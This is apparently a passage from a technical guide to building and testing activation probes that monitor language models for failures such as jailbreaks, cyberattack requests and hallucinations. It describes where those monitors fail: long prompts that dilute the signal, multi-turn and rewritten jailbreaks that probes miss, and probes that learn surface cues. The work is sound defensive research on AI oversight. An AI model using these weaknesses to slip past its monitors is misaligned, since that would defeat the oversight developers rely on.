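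Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found no such advantage on average across 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from spam and grammar to news topics. They simulated a developer choosing among five standard kinds of probe, then added sparse-feature probes to the options. The addition did not meaningfully improve the chosen probe's average score at any setting tested, with 2 to 1,024 training labels and 5% to 95% positives. In a separate test with up to half the training labels flipped, sparse-feature probes did no better on average than ordinary logistic probes.

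Sparse features can also be brittle. The feature for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French. Inspecting features helped them find labelling errors in a public grammar dataset, but an ordinary probe revealed the same errors.

Tillman and Mossing, by contrast, found that sparse features beat ordinary probes on most of their tasks, and they recommend sparse features when there is no compute to spare for a prompt. The two studies differ mainly in how they treat the tokens. Tillman and Mossing took each feature's maximum over the whole passage but gave the ordinary probe only the last token, because taking the maximum of raw activations works badly. Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token for both methods in their main experiments.

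When Kantamneni and colleagues also took the maximum over all tokens, the sparse-feature probes performed best on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% once the competing probes included attention probes, which can also use every token. Much of sparse features' apparent advantage may therefore come from using the whole text. Tillman and Mossing did not compare their sparse-feature probes with attention probes.

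This may not be the whole explanation, since Tillman and Mossing also used a different model, used an autoencoder that had been trained further on chat data, and gave each probe 1,000 features instead of 16 or 128. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the same point about other studies that disagree on sparse features, whose designs differ in too many ways to attribute the disagreement to any one of them. Kantamneni and colleagues did not test prompted probing, so the two studies do not conflict on it.

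Newer work mostly supports the negative result. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that an improved autoencoder beat older ones clearly on one benchmark but only marginally on the 113 datasets. Ordinary probes also did better than sparse features in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations whose true features are known. But those probes were trained on two million activations, so we can learn little from the comparison about small label budgets.

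Sparse features are most useful when a developer has no positive examples. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), a detector trained only on safe examples had an average AUROC of 0.692 on ordinary activations and 0.806 on sparse features. A developer with a few positive examples has little reason to train an autoencoder to extract sparse features.

### Choose the layer and settings without validation data

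Developers normally try several layers and settings and keep whichever does best on held-out examples. With a handful of labels, this fails because too many candidates get a perfect score. In Kantamneni and colleagues' smallest experiments, most methods tied at a validation AUROC of 1.

When several layers tie for the highest validation score, the tie-breaking rule can pick a bad one. Von Klinski and colleagues' rule for their lie-detection probes was to choose the earliest of the top-scoring layers. For two probes with very narrow training data, this would have picked layers 4 and 5, probably because the examples differed in a few obvious words and even an early layer could separate them perfectly. They used layers 22 and 36 instead, based on results from a separate role-play dataset.

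*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a layer search that needs no extra labels. It computes a difference of means at all 32 layers, scores each by cross-validation on the training data, and picks the earliest layer with the best score. With five positives, this search could produce the same ties.

Choosing a layer by its test score can make a probe look better than it is. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, in models of brain recordings, this inflated the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.

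Fixing the layer in advance, using results from other tasks, is safer. Across their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues got slightly better results about halfway through Llama-3.1-8B than at other depths. Tillman and Mossing found that about three-quarters of the way through GPT-4o worked well, with or without a prompt. Tyagi and Heimersheim chose their layer for Gemma based on Kantamneni and colleagues' results, so they used no positive examples to choose it. A layer between these two depths is a sensible default. A developer with plenty of labels for a related failure can use them to help narrow the choice.

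The strength of the regularisation penalty also needs a default. In the software library scikit-learn, the setting C controls it, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Tillman and Mossing got their best results on ordinary activations with C at 0.001, while Tyagi and Heimersheim kept it at 1. The right value depends on the scale of the activations, so neither number will suit every model.

The right value of C also depends on the number of examples. The software adds up the weighted losses of all the examples, and the standard class weights sum to the size of the training set. Going from five negatives to 1,750 therefore raises the total weight from 10 to 1,755 and makes the penalty about 175 times weaker relative to the losses. Keeping the same balance would require reducing C from 1 to about 0.006. Tyagi and Heimersheim left C unchanged in their main experiments, so for the linear probes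 their comparison varied the penalty as well as the number of negatives. They also ran a version that chose C by cross-validation, but that required extra labelled examples.

A probe based on class averages avoids this choice. Tyagi and Heimersheim's version takes a new activation's cosine similarity to the average positive and subtracts its cosine similarity to the average negative. This probe has nothing to tune, but it can't learn to ignore noisy directions. Lee and colleagues tested a compromise on hallucinations, a three-direction probe, which beat the full probe when there were 200 labels or fewer.

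The developer can still use the five failures for a rough check by leaving one out, training on the other four, and measuring the share of held-out normal transcripts that rank below the one left out. Doing this for each failure and averaging the five shares gives an estimate of AUROC. Under the toy model, if the true AUROC is 0.9, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.07. The check can therefore identify a useless layer, but it isn't precise enough to choose between two good ones. If a single failure ranks among the normal transcripts, it is worth rechecking, because either its label is wrong or it is a different kind of failure from the rest.

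### A recipe for one to ten positives

1. Reread every confirmed failure and remove any that is probably mislabelled. In the toy model, one error among five positives leaves the set worth about three.
2. Ask the model directly whether each text shows the failure, and see how well its answers rank the known cases. Tillman and Mossing found this a strong baseline that needs no training labels.
3. Fix a layer between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the model, the range in which Kantamneni and colleagues and Tillman and Mossing got their best results.
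4. Add a classification question that names the failure, and take the activation at its last token. The evidence for small label budgets comes from Tillman and Mossing, and David and Fomin add evidence on unfamiliar attacks. For deception, train an ordinary probe as well.
5. Train a linear probe on all the positives and all the normal examples, with equal total weight for each class and a penalty strengthened to match the larger training set. Using all the negatives added about 0.05 to AUROC in Tyagi and Heimersheim's tests. Nobody in these studies combined it with prompted probing, so the two gains may not add up.
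6. Leave out each failure in turn to check that the probe ranks it above most normal transcripts. Do this before creating synthetic examples, since a synthetic copy of the missing failure would make the check too easy.
7. Have a language model write one or two new positives for each real one, with the real ones in its prompt. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that this helped about as much as doubling the real positives, and that ten or twenty times as many did harm. Add harmless twins to the negatives as a precaution, then train the final probe on everything.

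## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the monitor

A developer who has trained a probe on ten known failures can rank conversations by score. The probe still needs a threshold before it can raise alarms, and finding out how often those alarms are right can take far more labels than training did. The developer needs about 3,000 normal examples to show that the monitor raises a false alarm on at most one normal conversation in 1,000. Showing that it catches at least 90% of failures takes 29 failures not used in training, and the monitor must catch all of them.

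### Setting the threshold on normal examples

Developers usually set the threshold from the false-positive rate they can tolerate. They score normal examples that were not in the training set and choose the threshold so that this fraction of the scores is at or above it. With 200 normal examples and a target of 5%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The 200 scores divide the range of possible scores into 201 intervals, and the score of a new normal conversation is equally likely to fall in any of them. Ten of the intervals lie above the threshold, so the false-positive rate averages 10/201, or just under 5%. This works for any distribution of scores. It also requires no examples of failures, which leaves all of them for training and testing.

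The average is taken over many possible samples of 200, but the developer has only one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the exact distribution of the true false-positive rate, which here is a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 191. In 95% of samples, the true rate lies between 2.4% and 8.4%. A developer who aimed for 5% has a one-in-twenty chance of getting more than 7.7% through sampling error alone. Using normal examples that don't resemble real inputs adds a further error, as it did for the thresholds that failed on real user prompts.

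According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the variance of the false-alarm rate is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the target rate and n is the number of normal examples. With a 5% target, the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points for 200 examples and 0.7 for 1,000. "A Gentle Introduction" recommends about 1,000 examples for most purposes, but its illustration uses a 10% target. At a 1% target, 1,000 examples give a standard deviation of 0.3 points, almost a third of the target. The relative error depends mainly on how many examples lie above the threshold. It is about the same for 200 examples at 5%, 1,000 at 1% and 10,000 at 0.1%, because about ten examples lie above the threshold in each case.

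The number of negative examples also limits how low the target false-positive rate can be. With 200, the strictest threshold the data support is the highest score among them, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.5% on average. The true rate is still above 1.5% one time in twenty.

A developer who needs 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate is no more than 5% should use the fifth-highest of the 200 scores instead of the tenth. The average false-positive rate is then 2.5%, and the monitor will miss some failures that the lower threshold would have caught. With more normal examples, the developer needs a smaller safety margin, so the monitor misses fewer of these failures.

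### Testing the false-positive rate

The test needs fresh normal examples. If the monitor's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it raises no alarm on n of them is (1 − p)^n. When it raises none, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. By the exact calculation, an upper bound of 0.1% requires 2,995 normal examples without an alarm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests for harmful outputs and gets 299 clean trials for a bound of 1%.

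A good monitor can easily fail such a test. If its false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 normal examples without an alarm. A larger test with 20,000 normal examples can allow up to 12 alarms and still support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. The same monitor would pass that test 79% of the time.

The developer should fix the size of the test in advance. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes a system that has to read long texts without a mistake. A perfect run on 299 texts supports a success rate of at least 99%. One mistake lowers that bound to 98.4%, and a test that tolerates one mistake needs 473 texts to support 99%. These bounds no longer apply if the developer sees one alarm and keeps adding examples until the figure looks acceptable.

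A developer can collect thousands of normal examples without having people label them all. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a failure, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including any, so the developer can treat the whole sample as normal and have someone read only the conversations that raise an alarm.

### Testing the detection rate

Failures are harder to spare for testing, but by the same arithmetic, a perfect score on only a few of them is weak evidence of a high detection rate. If the true detection rate is p, the monitor catches all n test failures with probability p^n. Setting this to 5% gives a lower bound on p of 0.05^(1/n). For five failures out of five, the bound is 0.05^0.2, or 55%, so a monitor that misses almost half of all failures could still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. Ten out of ten gives a bound of 74%.

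If the monitor misses some failures, the developer needs the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose the monitor catches eight of ten failures. The 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 44% to 97%, so the monitor could be poor or excellent. The lower end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching eight or more, and the upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching eight or fewer.

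The next table gives the number of test examples needed to support a claim with 95% confidence. A detection rate is measured on failures, where an error is a miss, and a false-positive rate is measured on normal examples, where an error is a false alarm.

| Claim | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches at least 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Catches at least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
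| Catches at least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| False alarms on at most 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| False alarms on at most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

All these figures assume that the test examples are independent and come from the same source as the cases the monitor will be used on. Kaur treats the source of the examples as a separate condition from sample size, and a larger test does not help to meet it. Because examples must also be independent, 29 transcripts from one incident do not count as 29 trials. In the test of long texts, each text contained about 43,700 events to read but counted as one trial, because mistakes within a text may be related. A developer should likewise count incidents rather than messages or tokens.

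The bounds also assume that the developer tests one finished monitor. If the developer tests five probes on the same 29 failures and keeps the best, a perfect score is weaker evidence, since that probe may have caught them all by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this when choosing instructions for a language model that blocks attacks. The researchers write candidate instructions using training data, test them on separate data, and divide the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. With five candidates, each bound must hold with 99% confidence instead of 95%, so showing a 90% detection rate requires catching 44 failures out of 44. Lowering the threshold after seeing which test failures the monitor missed has the same effect as trying another candidate.

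### One failure in 100,000 conversations

To estimate how many alarms will be real, a developer needs to know how common the failure is, as well as the monitor's detection and false-positive rates. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a failure, and the monitor catches 90% of failures with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In ten million conversations, the monitor would catch 90 of the 100 failures and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

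A second check can remove most of the false alarms. For example, a large language model, which takes more compute than the monitor, could read each flagged conversation in full. If it keeps 95% of the real failures and 1% of the false alarms, about 86 real failures and 100 false alarms remain. People would then have to read 186 conversations instead of 10,090, and almost half of them would be real failures. The overall detection rate drops from 90% to about 86%.

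The 1% figure has to hold for conversations that the probe has already flagged. These resemble failures more than ordinary conversations do, so the second check will probably make more mistakes on them. If it keeps 10% of the false alarms, 1,000 remain. The test examples for the second check should therefore come from the probe's false alarms.

Using two checks also greatly reduces the number of labelled examples needed to demonstrate a low false-positive rate. A single monitor would need a rate of 0.001% to raise only 100 false alarms here, and demonstrating this would take about 300,000 normal examples without an alarm. With two checks, about 3,000 normal examples can support a rate of 0.1% for the probe, and about 300 of its false alarms can support a rate of 1% for the second check. Each claim has 95% confidence, so together they have at least 90%. Collecting those 300 false alarms requires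 running the probe on about 300,000 conversations, but people label only the ones it flags. Showing that the second check keeps at least 90% of real failures takes another 29 failures that the probe has caught.

Reading alarms produces new labels, but only for conversations that scored above the threshold. The ten failures the probe missed are scattered among nearly ten million other conversations, so someone reading those at random would find about one failure per million conversations read.

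### When a language model supplies the labels

Developers often ask a language model to judge test examples because human labels are slow and expensive. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The judge used GPT-5.4-mini to score whether each answer complied with the harmful request, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attempt counted as successful only if the answer passed all three checks.

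The judge agreed with people on 89.0% of the attempts. It wrongly counted 8 of 354 failed attempts as successful (2.3%), but it missed 58 of 246 successful attempts (23.6%, 95% interval 18.7% to 29.3%).

Suppose a developer uses this judge to test a monitor on 1,000 attempts, 400 of which succeeded. The monitor really catches 80% of the successful attempts and raises alarms on 1% of the others. The judge labels about 319 attempts as successful and wrongly labels 94 real successes as negatives.

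| | True rate | Measured, if the errors are unrelated | Measured, if the judge also missed everything the monitor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 77% | 96% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 12% | 3% |

If the errors are unrelated, the monitor correctly flags 80% of the 94 mislabelled successes, and each of these counts as a false alarm. A developer who raised the threshold to cut the measured false-alarm rate from 12% to 1% would suppress correct alarms. In the last column, the judge has removed the hardest cases from the positives, so the monitor looks far better than it is. This is a particular risk when the same judge labelled the training data.

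The 23.6% depends on how Timm and colleagues chose the attempts. All the successful ones came from a sample of 400 in which the judge had labelled about half as successful. People found that 28% of the attempts it had labelled unsuccessful had in fact succeeded. If the judge had labelled only a fifth of attempts as successful, with the same error rate in each group, it would have missed 54% of the real successes. People rechecked only the 84 cases where the first human label disagreed with the judge. The recheck changed 18 labels and raised agreement from 86% to 89%, but it could not reveal mistakes that the judge and the first human label shared.

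Other judges make the opposite error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, and people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. This is a harsh test because the first judge had flagged every answer, including the harmless ones. For the same reason, it cannot show how many harmful answers that judge missed. The judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so a vote among several judges does not replace human labels.

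A developer can correct for a judge's errors after measuring them. Let q₁ be the share of real failures that the judge recognises, q₀ the share of normal examples it recognises, and p the share of all examples it labels as failures. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the true share of failures:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example above, p is 0.319, q₀ is 0.977 and q₁ is 0.764, so θ is 0.296/0.741, or 0.40, which matches the true share. To correct the monitor's detection rate, the developer can apply the formula separately to the examples that raised an alarm and to those that did not. The judge's error rates may differ between these groups, so people should label a sample from each.

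*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If this judge marks 30% of answers as right, the correction needs about 200 human labels to narrow the 95% interval for the true share of right answers to ten percentage points, even with unlimited judge labels. The paper recommends starting with about ten human labels of each class, then collecting more of whichever class contributes more uncertainty.

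The correction can make the estimate worse when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying it indiscriminately, because its variance grows as 1/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)². If q₀ + q₁ − 1 is 0.2, the variance is multiplied by 25. Even a fairly good judge can produce mostly false positives when failures are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a failure, a judge with the error rates Timm and colleagues measured would produce about 30 false positives for every true one. A person should therefore confirm every failure in a small test set and every alarm on a supposedly normal example.

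### Dividing 50 failures and 5,000 normal examples

Suppose a developer has 50 confirmed, independent failures and 5,000 normal examples, and can tolerate a false-positive rate of about 1%. One reasonable split is:

| Use | Failures | Normal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 | 1,000 |
| Threshold | 0 | 1,000 |
| Test | 30 | 3,000 |

The threshold is the tenth-highest of the 1,000 normal scores. The true false-positive rate will average 1% and will be above 1.6% about one time in twenty. If the monitor raises 30 alarms on the 3,000 normal test examples, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is 0.7% to 1.4%. If it catches 24 of the 30 test failures, the interval for the detection rate is 61% to 92%. It would have to catch all 30 to support a claim of 90% detection.

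This budget is too small to reliably support a claim of 0.1%. The developer could set the threshold at the highest of the 1,000 scores, but the monitor would then have to raise no alarms on 3,000 more examples. That happens only if the highest of all 4,000 scores is among the 1,000 used to set the threshold, which has a one in four chance.

Holding back 30 of the 50 failures also makes the probe worse. In the toy model with 50 effective dimensions and classes 3.5 standard deviations apart, a probe trained on 20 failures catches 80% of failures at a 1% false-positive rate, while one trained on all 50 catches 85%.

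Cross-validation avoids much of this loss by using each failure for both training and testing, in different rounds. The developer divides the failures into five groups of 10 and the normal examples into five groups of 1,000. In each round, one group of each kind is used for testing, another group of normal examples is used to set the threshold, and the remaining 40 failures and 3,000 normal examples are used to train the probe. After five rounds, each example has been tested once. The developer should add up the alarms across rounds rather than pool the raw scores, because the five probes' scores may be on different scales.

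If the five probes together catch 42 of the 50 failures, the usual formula gives an interval of 71% to 93% for the detection rate, narrower than the 61% to 92% from the fixed split. This interval is only approximate because the formula assumes 50 independent tests of one monitor, while these results come from five probes with overlapping training sets. The developer would then train a final probe on all 50 failures and 4,000 of the normal examples, and set its threshold on the other 1,000. New traffic can be used to measure the final monitor's false-positive rate, but because the monitor has not itself been tested on failures, its detection rate remains an estimate from the five earlier probes.

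A fixed split is better when other people must rely on a claim about one particular monitor, and cross-validation is better when the main aim is to make full use of 50 failures. Under either method, failures from the same incident belong in the same group, because otherwise the probe can score well by recognising the incident.

Cross-validation tests a monitor only on failures like those in the collection. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a linear probe that had a high AUROC in five-fold cross-validation on its training prompts but missed almost every SAA jailbreak on three of the four models.

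## When live data differ from the training examples

A probe can pass every test on the collection it was built from and still miss failures in live traffic, because many different probes fit a small training set equally well. With six training examples and 8,192 weights, a builder could add to w any vector perpendicular to all six activations without changing any training score, and at least 8,186 independent vectors meet that condition. Some of the probes that fit respond to the failure, while others respond to the topic, length or tone of the examples, or to a word that happens to appear mostly in examples with one label. These probes give different results only on text where the cue or the failure appears without the other, and a small training set may contain no such text.

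### Six examples and a seventh

Suppose a builder wants to flag high-stakes messages and each activation has just two entries. One grows with the stakes, and the other with how alarming the words are.

| Message | Stakes | Alarming words | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient has chest pains and no ambulance is free | 2 | 2 | High |
| A reactor's cooling pump has stopped | 3 | 2 | High |
| Emergency, there is a gas leak in our kitchen | 2 | 3 | High |
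| Which film should we watch tonight? | 0 | 0 | Low |
| How do I patch a bicycle tyre? | 1 | 0 | Low |
| I need a cake recipe to die for | 0 | 1 | Low |

A probe that uses only the stakes entry, with w = (1, 0) and b = −1.5, gives every high-stakes message a pre-sigmoid score of at least 0.5 and every other message a score of at most −0.5. A probe that uses only the alarming-words entry, with w = (0, 1) and the same b, does exactly as well and has the same training penalty.

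A seventh message arrives from someone who collected a food delivery through the emergency exit and wonders whether that was wrong. It has a value of 0 for stakes and 3 for alarming words. The stakes probe scores it 0.18, and the word probe scores it 0.82.

Standard training uses the difference of means, (2, 2), which weights both entries equally, so it would not choose the stakes probe. The seventh message then scores 6, above the halfway point of 5.3, and raises a false alarm. If the builder adds this message to the negatives, the difference of means becomes (2.1, 1.3). The message then scores 4.0, below the new halfway point of 4.9, and no longer raises an alarm. Adding a hundred more messages in which stakes and alarming words rise together would not have removed the false alarm.

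### From synthetic conversations to real ones

The food delivery message comes from McKenzie and colleagues. Their probe for high-stakes conversations flagged it, but classified it as low-stakes when they deleted the word "emergency".

They had tried to prevent such mistakes. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words. So they had it write pairs of situations first, and then messages for each situation in four languages and a range of tones, lengths and styles. They also trained a word-count classifier and removed messages containing the words it relied on most. Word counts alone could still classify the resulting 8,000 or so training examples with 89% accuracy, using words like "crisis" for high stakes and "delightful" for low.

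On new synthetic messages, the probes had an AUROC above 0.99. McKenzie and colleagues then tested them on six outside datasets: conversations with an AI assistant, tool-use requests, medical reports, doctor–patient conversations, social media posts about mental health, and multilingual prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The average AUROC fell to about 0.92. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%. A word-based classifier trained on the same synthetic data did far worse on the outside datasets, so the probes had learned much more than vocabulary.

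On the social media posts, the probes raised false alarms on fragments such as "What's the schedule?" On the tool-use requests, they missed cases where the stakes depended on facts outside the conversation. For example, looking up a share price is routine unless a company will trade directly on the answer. In handwritten tests, the probes gave lower scores to serious messages that contained jokes and to harmful requests that followed a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona.

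A dataset's similarity to the training data is a poor guide to how well a probe will do on it. The multilingual prompts were closest to the training data in vocabulary, but the AUROC was 0.90 on them and 0.95 on the assistant conversations, whose vocabulary was much further away. Unclear labels may explain part of this difference. GPT-4o labelled all six datasets, and two people checking its labels agreed with each other on only 58% of the multilingual prompts, but on 80% of the assistant conversations.

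### Adding 32 examples from the new setting

McKenzie and colleagues took the probe trained on synthetic data and trained it further on a few examples from the dataset where they would test it. They could do this for four of the six datasets, which had spare labelled examples. In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 examples raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any language model they tried as a monitor. Measured as 1 − AUROC, the probe's error fell by about a third with 32 examples and about two-thirds with 256. In the toy model, these AUROCs correspond to detection rates of 33%, 45% and 63% at a 1% false-positive rate.

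With few real examples, a probe trained first on synthetic data did much better than one trained only on the real examples. It still did better with 256 real examples, but by a smaller margin. Training on both kinds of data at once did slightly worse than training on synthetic data first and then adapting the probe to real data.

This is probably the best use of a small number of labels when a builder has a large synthetic dataset and can collect failures from the live setting. But 16 of the 32 examples were positives. If one conversation in 100,000 contains the failure, finding 16 would mean reading about 1.6 million randomly chosen conversations. The improvement was also on the same dataset that supplied the examples, so a monitor that covers four kinds of traffic may need 32 from each.

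### Long prompts

Prompt length caused the worst failures when Kramár and colleagues built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training set had 3,175 examples. Of these, 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and none had a long context. They made long test prompts by placing a harmful request before, after or inside large amounts of code. Harmless prompts built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

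The table shows how often each monitor raised a false alarm on long harmless prompts and how often it missed four kinds of attack. The rewritten attacks are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had turned into stories.

| Monitor | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 0.5% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% |
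| Attention probe | 0.0% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% |
| Linear probe, moving average then maximum | 14% | 2% | 5% | 3% | 14% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then maximum | 1.2% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1% | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 0.7% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% |

The ordinary attention probe fails because an attack token's share of the total weight shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Suppose the probe gives one token from the attack 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. That token gets 75% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000.

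Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but gives a long prompt more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, and tokens are independent. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens raises one 59% of the time. One maximum-based design flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The moving-average probe in the table missed few attacks of any kind but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

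Averaging within short windows before taking the maximum kept both kinds of error low on long prompts. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources. A builder without those resources or without long examples can therefore get most of the benefit by changing how the probe combines tokens.

The window design still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and more than 40% of the rewritten ones. The multi-turn misses may reflect a shortage of labels, since the training set had only 41 such attacks. The prompted language model did better on both kinds, so the text of many missed attacks contained enough evidence to identify them.

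Kramár and colleagues also trained each design 100 times on the same data, from different random starting points. For one design, the median weighted error on the test data was 0.076 and the lowest was 0.022. The run with the lowest validation error had a test error of 0.045. So probes trained on identical data can perform very differently on shifted data, and validation examples that lack the shift only partly help in choosing among them.

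### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A second monitor that uses more compute can correct some of these errors. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. This combination performed better than either monitor alone for every language model in their main comparison except the strongest, Llama-3.3-70B. One combination sent 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and performed as well as that model did alone on all of them.

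Combining the probe with even a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model improved the results, although that model alone was worse than the probe. The two monitors seem to make different mistakes. But a model of the same size without fine-tuning made the combination much worse than the probe alone.

Sending conversations that score near the median to the language model suits a test set that is half positive, because the two classes overlap there. In traffic with one failure per 100,000 conversations, the median conversation is harmless, so the language model would mostly review conversations that are clearly harmless. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend this rule for deployment.

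Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds instead. They kept the probe's classification when its score was below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sent the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, and one combination beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

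In a two-stage monitor, the language model can't catch an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because it never receives that prompt. This can happen when the probe has learned the wrong cue or when a long prompt dilutes the attack's signal. Before relying on the second stage, the builder should run both monitors on a sample with the expected shift and count how many missed attacks score below the lower threshold.

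### Benchmarks that give away the answer

If a test set shares a false cue with the training set, a good score is weak evidence that a detector works. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 hallucination detection methods on six datasets. Four of the datasets put the answer text in the prompt, so a detector can succeed by comparing wording. On HaluEval, a score based only on the similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer reached an AUROC of 0.98.

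That score uses the reference answer, which a monitor in use would not have, so it doesn't prove that the probes relied on wording. A second test is more convincing. A probe that reads changes between four upper layers of Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.96 on the supplied HaluEval answers but 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself.

The remaining two datasets contain freely written answers. On HaluBench, the best supervised probes reached 0.91, but the text-only score was 0.77, so the text may contain some cues to the labels. In RAGTruth, people marked whether answers agreed with retrieved documents. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their table gives 0.78 for a method that compares activations across ten sampled answers.

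One study calls RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark, but it used only 500 of the benchmark's answers, 400 of them for training. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 labelled replies and did far better on the same kind of task. A probe that scores near chance after 400 labels may therefore just need more labels.

Probes for harmful requests are also less accurate on unfamiliar data. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one collection of harmful requests and tested them on others. Accuracy on the training collection was at least 98.8%. On HarmBench, the probes detected between 0% and 31% of harmful requests, and probes on models with 70 billion parameters or more did no better than those on small models. The same probes flagged as harmful 5% to 21% of ordinary instructions from a dataset not used in training.

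These figures use the threshold set during training, so they don't distinguish between a probe that ranks new requests badly and one that ranks them well but gives them all lower scores. Fomin's test on held-out datasets found a much smaller drop in AUROC. Some of the misses on HarmBench might therefore disappear with a lower threshold, although this would also cause more false alarms.

Some probes still work on data that differ from their training examples. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a model links a fact in its prompt to the wrong entity. Without retraining, the probe identified these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models tested when only the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering information changed. When two of these changed at once, it did better on five of the six. The task is narrow and artificial,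 and outperforming the model's confidence doesn't guarantee a high detection rate, but the result shows that new wording alone doesn't always make a probe fail.

### Checks for false cues

The easiest check is to compare the probe with a word-count classifier. On Wang and colleagues' datasets, word-count classifiers had accuracies of 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%, which were close to those of the probes. We can learn little from a tie on familiar data, but the comparison becomes informative on data from a new source, where McKenzie and colleagues' probe still performed much better than the word-count classifier.

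Length needs its own baseline, because a word-count classifier may not isolate it. To calculate this baseline, the builder ranks the test examples by number of tokens and computes the AUROC. A value far above or below 0.5 means length could explain part of the probe's score. Length can also change sharply between training and use. McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic messages averaged 99 tokens, while the averages for their outside datasets ranged from 23 to 804.

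Minimal pairs test whether a monitor is reacting to a particular word. The builder writes a few harmless messages containing the word, removes or replaces it, and compares the scores. A builder can write twenty pairs in an hour, and the labels are obvious. Wang and colleagues ran a larger version of this test with harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process, and their probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

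Random labels can reveal a different fault, information leaking between the training and test sets. The builder shuffles the training labels, retrains the probe and tests it on held-out examples whose labels have also been shuffled. The AUROC should average about 0.5, as it did for Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe on TruthfulQA (0.502). A clearly higher value suggests a leak. If the data contain several versions of each example, all versions should get the same random label, so that the probe can score well only by recognising the example, as the probe for dangerous robot instructions did.

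The shuffled-label check can't detect a false cue, because shuffling also breaks the link between the cue and the label. A probe that responds only to the word "emergency" can therefore pass it.

The most informative check is to hold out an entire source from training, as a builder can do with a family of jailbreaks. Each source needs both positive and negative examples. The builder should calculate AUROC on the held-out source, along with the detection and false-positive rates at the threshold already chosen. If AUROC stays high but the rates change, the problem is the threshold. If AUROC drops too, the probe has learned something specific to the other sources.

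### When the model changes

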